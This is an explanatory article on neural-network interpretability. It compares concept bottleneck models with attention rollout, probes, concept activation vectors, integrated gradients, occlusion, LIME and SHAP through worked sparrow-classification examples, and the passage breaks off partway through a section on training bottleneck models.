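# Concept Bottlenecks Compared with Attention Analysis, Probing and Feature Attribution

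## Explaining a finished model versus building explanation into it

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, using millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights from examples. The trained network may be very accurate, but nobody can tell from its weights why it gave a particular photograph a particular name. Researchers have tried to explain these outputs in two ways. Most apply a separate method to the trained network, such as attention analysis, probing or feature attribution. Others redesign the network so that it must compute its output from quantities a person can understand. A concept bottleneck model (CBM), for example, first predicts named properties of the input, such as "striped chest", and then predicts the answer from those properties.

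### Inside the network

Each layer of a network computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives, and the list at an intermediate layer is called a hidden state. The last layer turns the final hidden state into logits, one raw score for each possible output, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The last layer's computation is often simple. In a typical language model, each possible output word *y* has its own list of weights *W_y*, and the model computes the word's logit by multiplying each entry of the final hidden state *h* by the matching weight and adding the results: ℓ_y = h · W_y. The hard part is understanding how the earlier layers computed *h*.

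The transformer, the design behind current language models and many image models, splits its input into pieces (words or word fragments in text, small square patches in images) and keeps a hidden state for each piece. In every layer, each position gathers content from other positions, and the attention weights are the proportions it takes from each. One position might take 60 per cent from a single patch and the rest from all the others. After a few layers, each hidden state mixes content from many parts of the input, which makes it harder to interpret any single position.

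### One sparrow, four explanations

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, trained a concept bottleneck model to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows, using a public collection of annotated bird photographs. An ordinary network could do the same job. A useful comparison is a hypothetical transformer, trained on the same photographs only to identify the species, that has just mistaken one species for the other.

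In attention analysis, a researcher examines the attention weights to see which patches the network drew on most, perhaps those covering the bird's chest. Probing takes more work because the researcher has to collect photographs of birds with and without striped chests, record the network's hidden state for each, and train a small classifier (the probe) to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about stripes. Feature attribution scores each patch or pixel by its contribution to the logit of one species, for example by measuring how far the logit falls when a grey square covers the patch. The grey square is the baseline, which represents the absence of the feature. If the input were a birdwatcher's written description, the scores would be assigned to words instead.

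Attention analysis shows where the network looked, probing shows what information it holds, and feature attribution shows which pixels or words mattered. A concept bottleneck shows which named properties led the model to predict a particular species. Bogani and colleagues gave their model six properties: warm-colored eyebrow, warm-colored chest, plain sides, crested head, white throat and striped chest. Three point to one species and three to the other. The first half of the model, the concept encoder, rates each property between −1 (absent) and 1 (present). The second half, the label predictor, multiplies each rating by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a logit.

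In the illustration that opens their paper, the encoder misses a striped chest and the model predicts the wrong species. When the user marks the chest as striped, the model predicts the right one. The user can calculate the effect of such a correction in advance, which a high attention weight on the chest would not allow. For example, if the encoder rated the stripes at −0.5 and the user sets them to 1, the logit changes by 1.5 times the weight for stripes.

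The same model shows how similar a bottleneck can be to probing. Its encoder consists of CLIP, a general-purpose image network whose weights the researchers left unchanged, and six small classifiers that each predict one property from CLIP's output. Each classifier on its own is a probe, but the label predictor receives only the six classifiers' outputs, whereas an ordinary network makes no use of a probe's output.

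Information in a network is decodable if a probe can read it, and used if changing it changes the output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that even a perfectly accurate probe is compatible with a network whose output does not depend on the probed property. A sparrow classifier that began as a general image network might hold the colour of the throat in its hidden states yet compute the species from the chest alone. In a concept bottleneck, the label predictor receives only the concept values. However, a value named "striped chest" may carry information beyond whether the chest is striped, a defect that researchers call leakage.

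### Faithful and plausible explanations

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, distinguish post-hoc explanations, which are produced after a model has been trained without regard for explanation, from intrinsic interpretability, where the explanation is built into the architecture. Attention does not fit neatly into either category. The weights take part in the computation, and researchers at first counted them as built-in explanations. However, ordinary training does not require a large weight to mark an important word, and because hidden states mix content from different positions, a large weight on one position need not mean that the word there mattered. In practice, people read attention weights off models trained only to predict well, so attention analysis is a post-hoc method.

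An explanation can be convincing without being correct, whether it is built into a model or produced afterward. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language-processing software, distinguishes these qualities. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A heat map that highlights a sparrow's chest will seem plausible to birdwatchers, who look there too, but the classifier may have responded to the grass behind the bird. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

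They conclude that faithfulness cannot be measured by asking people whether an explanation looks good or by testing whether it helps them perform better. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, reject the silly ones and make better decisions, even though the highlights were designed to be unrelated to the model's computation. They also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always reveal a difference between the two, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They prefer to judge how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

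For language models, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues turn the idea into two testable conditions. First, the explanation must predict how much an intervention on the model changes the logit, to within a stated tolerance. Second, the intervention must put the model in a state that its training covered. The grey square over the sparrow's chest may well break the second condition. If no training photograph contained a grey square, the drop in the logit partly reflects the network's response to an unfamiliar image, and we can't tell how much of it is due to the missing chest. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which develops models with built-in interpretability, and their definition suits such models. It is still more useful than an appeal to the model's "reasoning", because it specifies something to measure. Other researchers use other measures, which can give conflicting results,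 and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

The best-known argument for built-in interpretability comes from Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that decisions about bail, parole, medicine and other matters that can ruin lives should rest on models people can understand directly, and that explaining an opaque model is a poor substitute. By an explanation she means a second model that reproduces most of the original's behaviour. If it reproduced all of it, nobody would need the original. She concludes that explanations "must be wrong" in some cases, and that a user who knows one in ten is wrong has little reason to trust any of them.

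A simple model that reproduces another model's outputs does not necessarily explain them, because it may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that never received it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations.

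She also objects that heat maps for images show which region mattered but not what the network did with it. She shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. In the same way, a highlighted chest could be evidence for either sparrow.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate than opaque ones, a belief that leads many people to accept opaque models. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Her evidence on images is more limited. She describes a network that recognises birds, such as the clay-colored sparrow, by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs. It is roughly as accurate as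 the opaque network it came from. She grants that interpretable models take more computation and more expert time. For certain high-stakes decisions, she would consider a rule that forbids a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

The argument supports the slogan only for an explanation offered as a replacement for the whole model. A narrower explanation, such as "Covering the chest lowers the Savannah logit by two", may be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model. COMPAS and the husky are the harder cases to answer, because there the explanation fits the model's outputs but still misleads.

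### The defence of post-hoc methods

Defenders of post-hoc methods argue that they apply to any existing model, so nobody has to give up accuracy to use them (*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, 2025). Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues add that insurers and lenders usually lack the staff to design an interpretable model, so they can either pick a decision tree that performs worse or take a ready-made network and explain it afterwards. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites a moral argument from medicine, that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This argument applies only where the opaque model really is better, which Rudin disputes. Whether it is better will depend on the data, and the answer will differ between a table of prior offences and a photograph.

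A bottleneck also needs a list of concepts before training starts, and someone has to label examples of each. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) says this labelling takes enormous human effort, though language models can now do some of it. Just six sparrow concepts took 28,470 labels. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues found no suitable list for text in general, so they built one of over 33,000 concepts and used it to annotate more than a trillion tokens, the word-sized pieces that a language model reads.

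A fixed list of concepts limits what a user can discover, which may be a bigger problem than cost. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues mention a hospital whose hiring process accepted only applicants with programming experience for jobs that consisted of typing patient data into a computer. They use the example to criticize fairness metrics, which cover only the attributes someone thought to measure, but the criticism applies equally to concept lists. If the sparrow encoder treats tall grass as a sign of a striped chest, none of the six ratings will show this, but a map of pixel scores could.

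Other defenders accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they are still useful. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that human experts' explanations also often fail to match the process behind their judgments, yet people rely on them. It argues that doctors need to be able to predict how the output would change with the input and notice when the output is wrong. It cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the software marked the regions behind its output. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a similar case for science, where an approximate explanation can suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test.

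These are good reasons to think that post-hoc explanations can help, but they do not establish that the explanations are faithful, as the invented system with the punctuation marks shows. How much that matters depends on whether anyone can check the result by other means. A chemist can test a suggestion in the laboratory, but a defendant usually has no comparable way to check a risk score.

Built-in interpretability deserves the same suspicion. Jacovi and Goldberg treat it as a claim until someone has proved it, and they cite attention as a warning. *No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition. In the sparrow model, only the last step, the weighted sum of six ratings, is readable. Why CLIP's output led to a high rating for "white throat" is as unclear as anything in an ordinary network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues concede the general point, and promise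 valid answers to specified questions rather than an understanding of every part.

### Three questions for every method

These general arguments don't show how well a given method works on a given model. To judge that, a prospective user needs to know what the method can reveal, especially whether it identifies information that the model uses or only information that it holds. The user also needs to know whether the method permits intervention, so that a person who finds that the model missed a bird's stripes can correct the error and get a better answer. Finally, the user needs to know how the method fails. Some failures are easy to catch, such as a striped chest marked absent on a plainly striped bird. Others are hard to catch because the output looks correct, as when a rating is right about the stripes but also encodes information about the grass.

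## How attention analysis, probing and feature attribution work

Attention analysis takes the least extra work because a transformer already computes attention weights as it processes an input. Probing requires labelled examples. Feature attribution usually needs no labels, but most methods run the network many more times on altered copies of the input.

### Attention weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the way it computes attention. In each layer, the network multiplies the hidden state at every position by three learned matrices, which gives each position three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To find how much one position draws on another, the network multiplies the first position's query by the second position's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It divides this score by √d_k, where d_k is the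 number of entries in a key. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all positions, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Each position receives the sum of all the value vectors, multiplied by their weights. If the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of every position, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

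Image classifiers often add one extra position to the patches, usually labelled CLS, and compute the logits from its final hidden state. Suppose each key has four entries, and the query at CLS has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the keys of three patches showing a sparrow's chest, its head and some grass. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. CLS then receives 0.67 times the chest's value vector, plus 0.24 times the head's, plus 0.09 times the grass's.

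The division keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of queries and keys vary independently with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d_k, the number of entries in each vector, so longer vectors tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores slow training by pushing the softmax into a region where it hardly responds to small changes.

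An attention map shows the weights but not the value vectors. A patch with a weight of 0.67 contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero, and two patches with equal weights may contribute quite different things.

Transformers also produce many attention weights. Each layer of the original transformer runs eight attention calculations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices, then joins their outputs and multiplies them by another matrix. The encoder, the half that reads the input, has six such layers, so one input produces 48 tables of weights. For a photograph cut into 196 patches, those tables hold about 1.8 million weights. Researchers can study one head at a time, and Vaswani and colleagues noticed heads whose weights seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. But to get a single map for the sparrow photograph, researchers have to decide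 how to combine the heads and layers.

### Attention rollout

Averaging the heads of the last layer is the simplest choice, and a poor one, because the hidden states there already mix content from many patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which follows the weights back to the input. In each layer they average the heads into one matrix W and mix it in equal parts with the identity matrix I:

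A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which adds a position's existing hidden state to the attention output. The method then multiplies the matrices of all L layers, R = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁, and takes the row of R for CLS.

A case with two layers and two positions, CLS and the chest patch, shows the effect. CLS gives the chest patch 80 per cent of its attention in the first layer and 20 per cent in the second, while the chest patch attends only to itself. After the mixing step, the chest patch's share in CLS is 0.4 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second. Content from the chest patch can reach the final CLS state by two routes. It can enter CLS in the first layer and stay there (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36), or remain at its own position in the first layer and enter CLS in the second (1 × 0.1 = 0.1). Rollout adds the two routes and gives the chest patch 0.46, compared with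 its raw weight of 0.2 in the last layer.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, on a small transformer that predicts whether the verb after a phrase like "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. Above the third layer, the raw attention weights were almost uniform. To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They then correlated these changes with the attention scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order. In the last layer, the average correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a second model, which judged the sentiment of sentences, they used gradients to measure importance, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout clearly helped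 on the first model, but these results give no reason to expect the same gain everywhere.

Their alternative, attention flow, treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from each input word to the chosen position. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer of the verb model, but it takes far more computation on long inputs, because doubling the number of words multiplies the computation by sixteen, compared with four for rollout.

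Rollout leaves out the value vectors, the learned transformations between attention steps, and the actual size of what each layer adds, using a conventional equal mix instead. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses terms such as "information flow" only for what the multiplied matrices encode, and does not claim to trace the exact hidden states. The formula also contains no logits. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) values rollout because attention matrices are part of the network's own computation, but notes that the map is the same whichever class has the highest logit. A birdwatcher who wants to know why the network preferred Savannah to Le Conte's would get the same map for both species. *GMAR* (2025), a variant for image transformers, uses gradients to weight the heads instead of averaging them equally.

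Models that generate text need a further correction. They block each position from attending to later ones, so early words receive more attention because more positions can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising to correct for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model by appending the answer to the prompt and counting only attention from the answer's positions. With images in the prompt, the maps showed large artefacts at the last two patches, perhaps caused by the same blocking.

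### Probes

To probe for striped chests, the researcher takes the hidden state h of each labelled photograph from one layer and usually trains a linear classifier on it:

P(striped) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b but leaves the network unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on photographs not used to train it, and compares this with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. If 80 per cent of the birds have striped chests, a probe that is right 80 per cent of the time does no better than guessing "striped" for every bird.

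Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained a separate probe at each of many layers to predict the same categories as the network, applying softmax(Wh + b) to the layer's activations h. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost continuously from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent at the last block measured.

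This fall can happen even though a layer can't add information about the photograph that the layer before it lacked. A linear probe measures how easily a weighted sum can extract a property at some layer, not whether the property is there at all. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as a long string of code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person recognise the lion in time to run.

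A property can be easy to extract even from an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio put probes on a network for recognising handwritten digits, with its weights still random, the error dropped from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. A researcher who wants to attribute a property to training should therefore probe an untrained copy of the network too.

A probe can also have too many inputs. The first layers of Inception v3, another image network, produce a few million numbers per photograph, and a single probe on them may take up several gigabytes. With so many weights, the probe can memorise the labels of its training photographs. To reduce the inputs, Alain and Bengio used a fixed random selection of the numbers in Inception v3 and averaged over neighbouring image positions in ResNet-50.

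Some researchers use a small neural network as the probe instead of a linear classifier, because a weighted sum misses certain patterns. Suppose a chest is striped exactly when one of two entries in the hidden state is positive and the other is negative. No linear probe can separate striped from unstriped chests, but a probe with one extra layer can. However, the more a probe can compute, the harder it is to tell whether the network had already computed the property or the probe computed it. Researchers have developed a series of control experiments to address this problem.

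The basic probing procedure has changed little for language models. *LPASS* (2025), which uses probes in work on detecting vulnerable code, describes the typical setup as a linear classifier after each layer, trained on examples made for one property. A simple property is the number of lines in a piece of code. Researchers have also used such probes to study hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce.

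### Concept activation vectors

A linear probe for stripes also defines a direction in the hidden states, along which the probe's score for "striped" rises fastest. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) calls this direction a concept activation vector. The paper's method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), measures how the network's output responds when the hidden state changes slightly in that direction.

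The user collects pictures of the concept, perhaps striped objects of any kind, and a set of random pictures. In some experiments Kim and colleagues used just 30 concept pictures from a search engine. A linear classifier learns to separate the hidden states of the two sets, and the vector v, scaled to length 1, points at right angles to the boundary between them. For each photograph x of a Savannah sparrow, the user then computes the gradient of the Savannah logit ℓ with respect to the hidden state h(x), which lists how fast the logit rises with each entry, and takes its dot product with v:

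S(x) = ∇ℓ(h(x)) · v

If the hidden state had only two entries, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), then S would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Moving the hidden state a tiny distance towards "striped" would raise the logit by 0.4 times that distance. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs that have a positive S. If 80 of 100 Savannah photographs have a positive S, the score is 0.8.

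Because the score counts only signs, a concept that raises the logit by a trivial amount in every photograph gets the maximum score of 1. A random set of pictures also produces a vector and a score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and accept a concept only if a statistical test shows that its average score differs from 0.5.

A vector that passes the test may still represent something other than the concept it is named after. One check is to sort unrelated pictures by how closely their hidden states match the vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, so the vector apparently represented business suits. For closely related concepts, such as striped and dotted textures, they train the classifier on one against the other to get a direction specific to the difference.

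TCAV goes further than a probe because it measures how sensitive the network's output is to a concept. The result applies to a whole class of photographs, and the network's designers never had to label the concept. But TCAV only covers very small changes to the hidden state, so it may not predict the effect of a larger change, such as removing a bird's stripes.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

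Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input affects a model's output. The simplest version computes the gradient of a logit with respect to each pixel, ∂ℓ/∂x_i. If the gradient at one pixel is 0.02, brightening that pixel by one unit raises the logit by roughly 0.02, as long as the change is small. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used these gradients to produce a saliency map for a given image and class. Many users multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, by analogy with a linear model, in which each input adds exactly its weight times its value to the total.

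A network is not linear, however, and its response to an input may level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and a gradient map would assign x no importance, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. A gradient map could miss a sparrow's stripes in the same way if the bird is so heavily striped that one more stripe makes no difference to the output.

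Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. For input feature i and network output F,

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average gradient along a straight line from baseline to input, and the first factor is the feature's change along that line. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the change is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1.

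This equals f(2) − f(0) because the attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps, so if the attributions do not add up to that difference, the user needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

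They also applied the method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer required. As expected, it gave high scores to "how many" in questions that call for a number. It also showed that the network associated the name "Charles" with yes-or-no questions because of an accident in the training data.

Other paths from baseline to input also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only one that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of conditions that uniquely identify the method.

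### Occlusion

Occlusion, the grey-square method from the sparrow example, needs no calculus:

score of region i = f(x) − f(x with region i covered)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made "tennis ball" the most probable label. The size of the square affects the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

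Covering one region at a time can miss evidence that occurs twice. Suppose a network outputs 1 for Savannah if it detects stripes on the left or right of the chest, and 0 otherwise, and the bird has stripes on both sides. Covering either side leaves the output at 1, because the stripes on the other side are enough. Occlusion therefore gives both regions a score of 0, even though the output depends only on them.

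### LIME

To notice that A and B can replace each other, a method has to remove them together as well as singly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which removes random combinations. It divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels and generates many copies with some patches greyed out. For text, it removes words. Each copy corresponds to a list z of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a patch is present. LIME runs the network on every copy and fits a constant plus a weighted sum, g(z) = c + w · z, to the outputs by minimising

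Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the original. Copies closer to the original count more, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls as D grows. LIME keeps only the K most useful patches or words (ten in one of the paper's image examples) and presents their weights as the explanation.

For the two striped regions, the weights depend on σ. If all four combinations of A and B count equally, the best fit gives each region a weight of 0.5. If σ is very small, the combination with both regions missing hardly counts, and both weights shrink towards 0, the value that occlusion gives. By choosing σ, the user decides how large a neighbourhood to explain, but the resulting map does not show that choice.

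Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The influential words LIME listed included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a quirk of message headers. However, LIME can explain predictions only in terms of image patches or words, so it can't show that a model labelled a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint.

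### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a network, it considers every order in which the input features could arrive, records how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and averages over all the orders. With M features,

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum is over every set S of features without i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only those features are present. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

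The two striped regions, A and B, can be added in two orders. Adding A first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it after B changes nothing. A's average contribution is therefore 0.5, and B's is 0.5 for the same reason, so together they account for the whole output of 1.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used Shapley values to develop a family of attribution methods named SHAP. They define v(S), the value of a feature subset S, as the model's expected output given only those features. The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. The exact calculation covers every subset of features, and 196 image patches have about 10⁵⁹ subsets, so every practical version is an approximation.

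Kernel SHAP, their method for any model, fits a weighted sum to the outputs as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the answer is the Shapley value. A combination with s of the M features present counts as

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. With four patches, combinations of one or three patches each count 0.25 and combinations of two count 0.125. Combinations with almost nothing present thus count as much as those with almost everything, whereas LIME favours copies close to the original.

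Shapley values and integrated gradients both divide the full change in the output among the inputs, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Similarly, a bakery with enough flour for one cake and enough eggs for three can make only one cake. Flour is the scarcer ingredient all along the straight line from baseline to input, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. The Shapley method gives each ingredient half, because neither makes a cake alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective, which seems right because the two methods measure different things about the same function.

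Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values agree when the model is a weighted sum and they use the same baseline. Each gives feature i its weight times its difference from the baseline, w_i(x_i − x′_i). The label predictor of the sparrow bottleneck is a weighted sum, so the choice of method would not matter there. The choice does matter in an ordinary network, where differences between two maps are a sign that features interact or that their effects level off.

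### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP all need a way to represent a missing feature, and the choice can change the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and carries no signal of its own. The second condition matters because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the altered microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest solid black for images, since it tends to give cleaner maps than random noise, which also contains no object.

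A drawback of a black baseline is that integrated gradients always assigns 0 to black pixels, because it multiplies by the difference between each pixel and its baseline. If the stripes on a sparrow's chest were pure black, the method would assign them 0 and credit the paler feathers between them.

LIME greys out patches of an image. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using an average over the values that the missing features are likely to take, given the remaining ones. In practice, users often replace missing features with values from other examples, as if the features were independent. In photographs, this can put one bird's chest beneath another bird's head. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such unfamiliar combinations distort Shapley attributions, much as an unfamiliar grey square can distort occlusion results.

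For text, they use a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word at the network's input. No real word has this vector, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs avoid unfamiliar inputs by changing the training. Their language model learns by reconstructing text in which a mask has replaced some of the words, so throughout training the mask marks positions that hold no information. Replacing a word with the mask then produces the kind of input the model was trained on, which makes the mask a better baseline than zeros or grey patches. However, users can't add it to an ordinary model that has already been trained.

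### Access, labels and cost

Someone who can use a model only through a company's interface usually can't see its attention weights, hidden states or gradients. They can still use occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP if the interface returns scores or probabilities, because these methods need nothing else from the model. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) counts this as an advantage of occlusion. The table assumes a photograph and one chosen class.

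| Method | Access to the model | Labels and other material | Computation | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | None | One run, then one matrix product per layer | A share for each patch, the same for every class |
| Probe | Hidden states | Examples labelled for the property | One run per example, then training a small classifier | Accuracy for one property at one layer |
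| TCAV | Hidden states and gradients | Concept pictures, random pictures, photographs of the class | One run per picture, one gradient per class photograph, typically 500 small classifiers | The share of a class that responds positively to a concept |
| Gradient | Gradients | None | One run forwards and one backwards | A signed score for each pixel |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | A baseline | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Signed scores that add up to the change from the baseline |
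| Occlusion | Outputs | A filler for covered regions | One run per covered region | The fall in the output for each region |
| LIME | Outputs | A filler for missing patches | Often thousands of runs | Signed weights for a few patches |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | Background examples | Often thousands of runs | Signed scores that add up to the change from the average output |

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network with LIME. For a random forest, which takes much less computation to run, they needed less than three seconds with 5,000 samples on a laptop. Hardware has improved since, but models have grown. *AtMan* reports that LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand runs on large language models, which it describes as impractical, and instead manipulates attention inside the model. Users can also reduce the number of runs by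 scoring whole sentences of a prompt instead of single words, if they can accept a less detailed explanation.

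## How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model produces its explanation in the same run as its prediction, so most of the work comes earlier, in labelling and training. Researchers had built similar face and animal recognisers by 2009, but networks trained directly on the answers soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and compared several ways of training them.

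### The encoder and the label predictor

If g is the concept encoder and f is the label predictor, an input x has the concept values ĉ = g(x), and the whole model is

ŷ = f(g(x))

Two photographs with the same concept values therefore get the same prediction, however much they differ in other ways.

Suppose a model decides whether a bird belongs to species A using two concepts, each with a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present):

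ℓ_A = 2.0 × striped chest − 1.5 × warm-coloured chest

For one photograph, the encoder predicts 0.2 for the stripes and 0.6 for the warm colour. The logit is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^−ℓ) converts it into a probability of 0.38, so the model rejects species A. A user who can see the stripes changes 0.2 to 1. The logit rises to 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1 and the probability to 0.75, so the model accepts species A. The correction doesn't change the encoder, which may miss the stripes on the next bird too.

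Koh and colleagues emphasise that correcting a value inside the model does not show what would happen if the property itself changed. They give the example of swelling, which might accompany severe knee arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could improve its estimate of the arthritis, even if reducing the patient's swelling would not affect the arthritis.

The label predictor can also be a small neural network, such as the three-layer one that Koh and colleagues used for knee X-rays. Users can still change a concept and see how the prediction changes, but they can't work out the effect from a single weight, because the effect depends on the values of the other concepts.

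### Two losses and three ways to train

Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to have one output per concept. They then train it on examples labelled with both the concepts c and the right answer y. A concept loss L_C measures how far the predicted concepts are from their labels, and a task loss L_Y does the same for the final prediction. For yes-or-no questions, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the bird in the example belongs to species A and has a striped, warm-coloured chest, the concept loss is −ln 0.2 − ln 0.6 = 2.12 and the task loss is −ln 0.38 = 0.97.

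In independent training, the encoder learns from the concept labels, and the label predictor learns from the true concepts rather than the encoder's predictions. The label predictor is therefore exposed to the encoder's mistakes only when the model is in use. Sequential training trains the encoder first, freezes it, and then trains the label predictor on its outputs. If the encoder is often wrong about stripes, the label predictor can learn to give them less weight.

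Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

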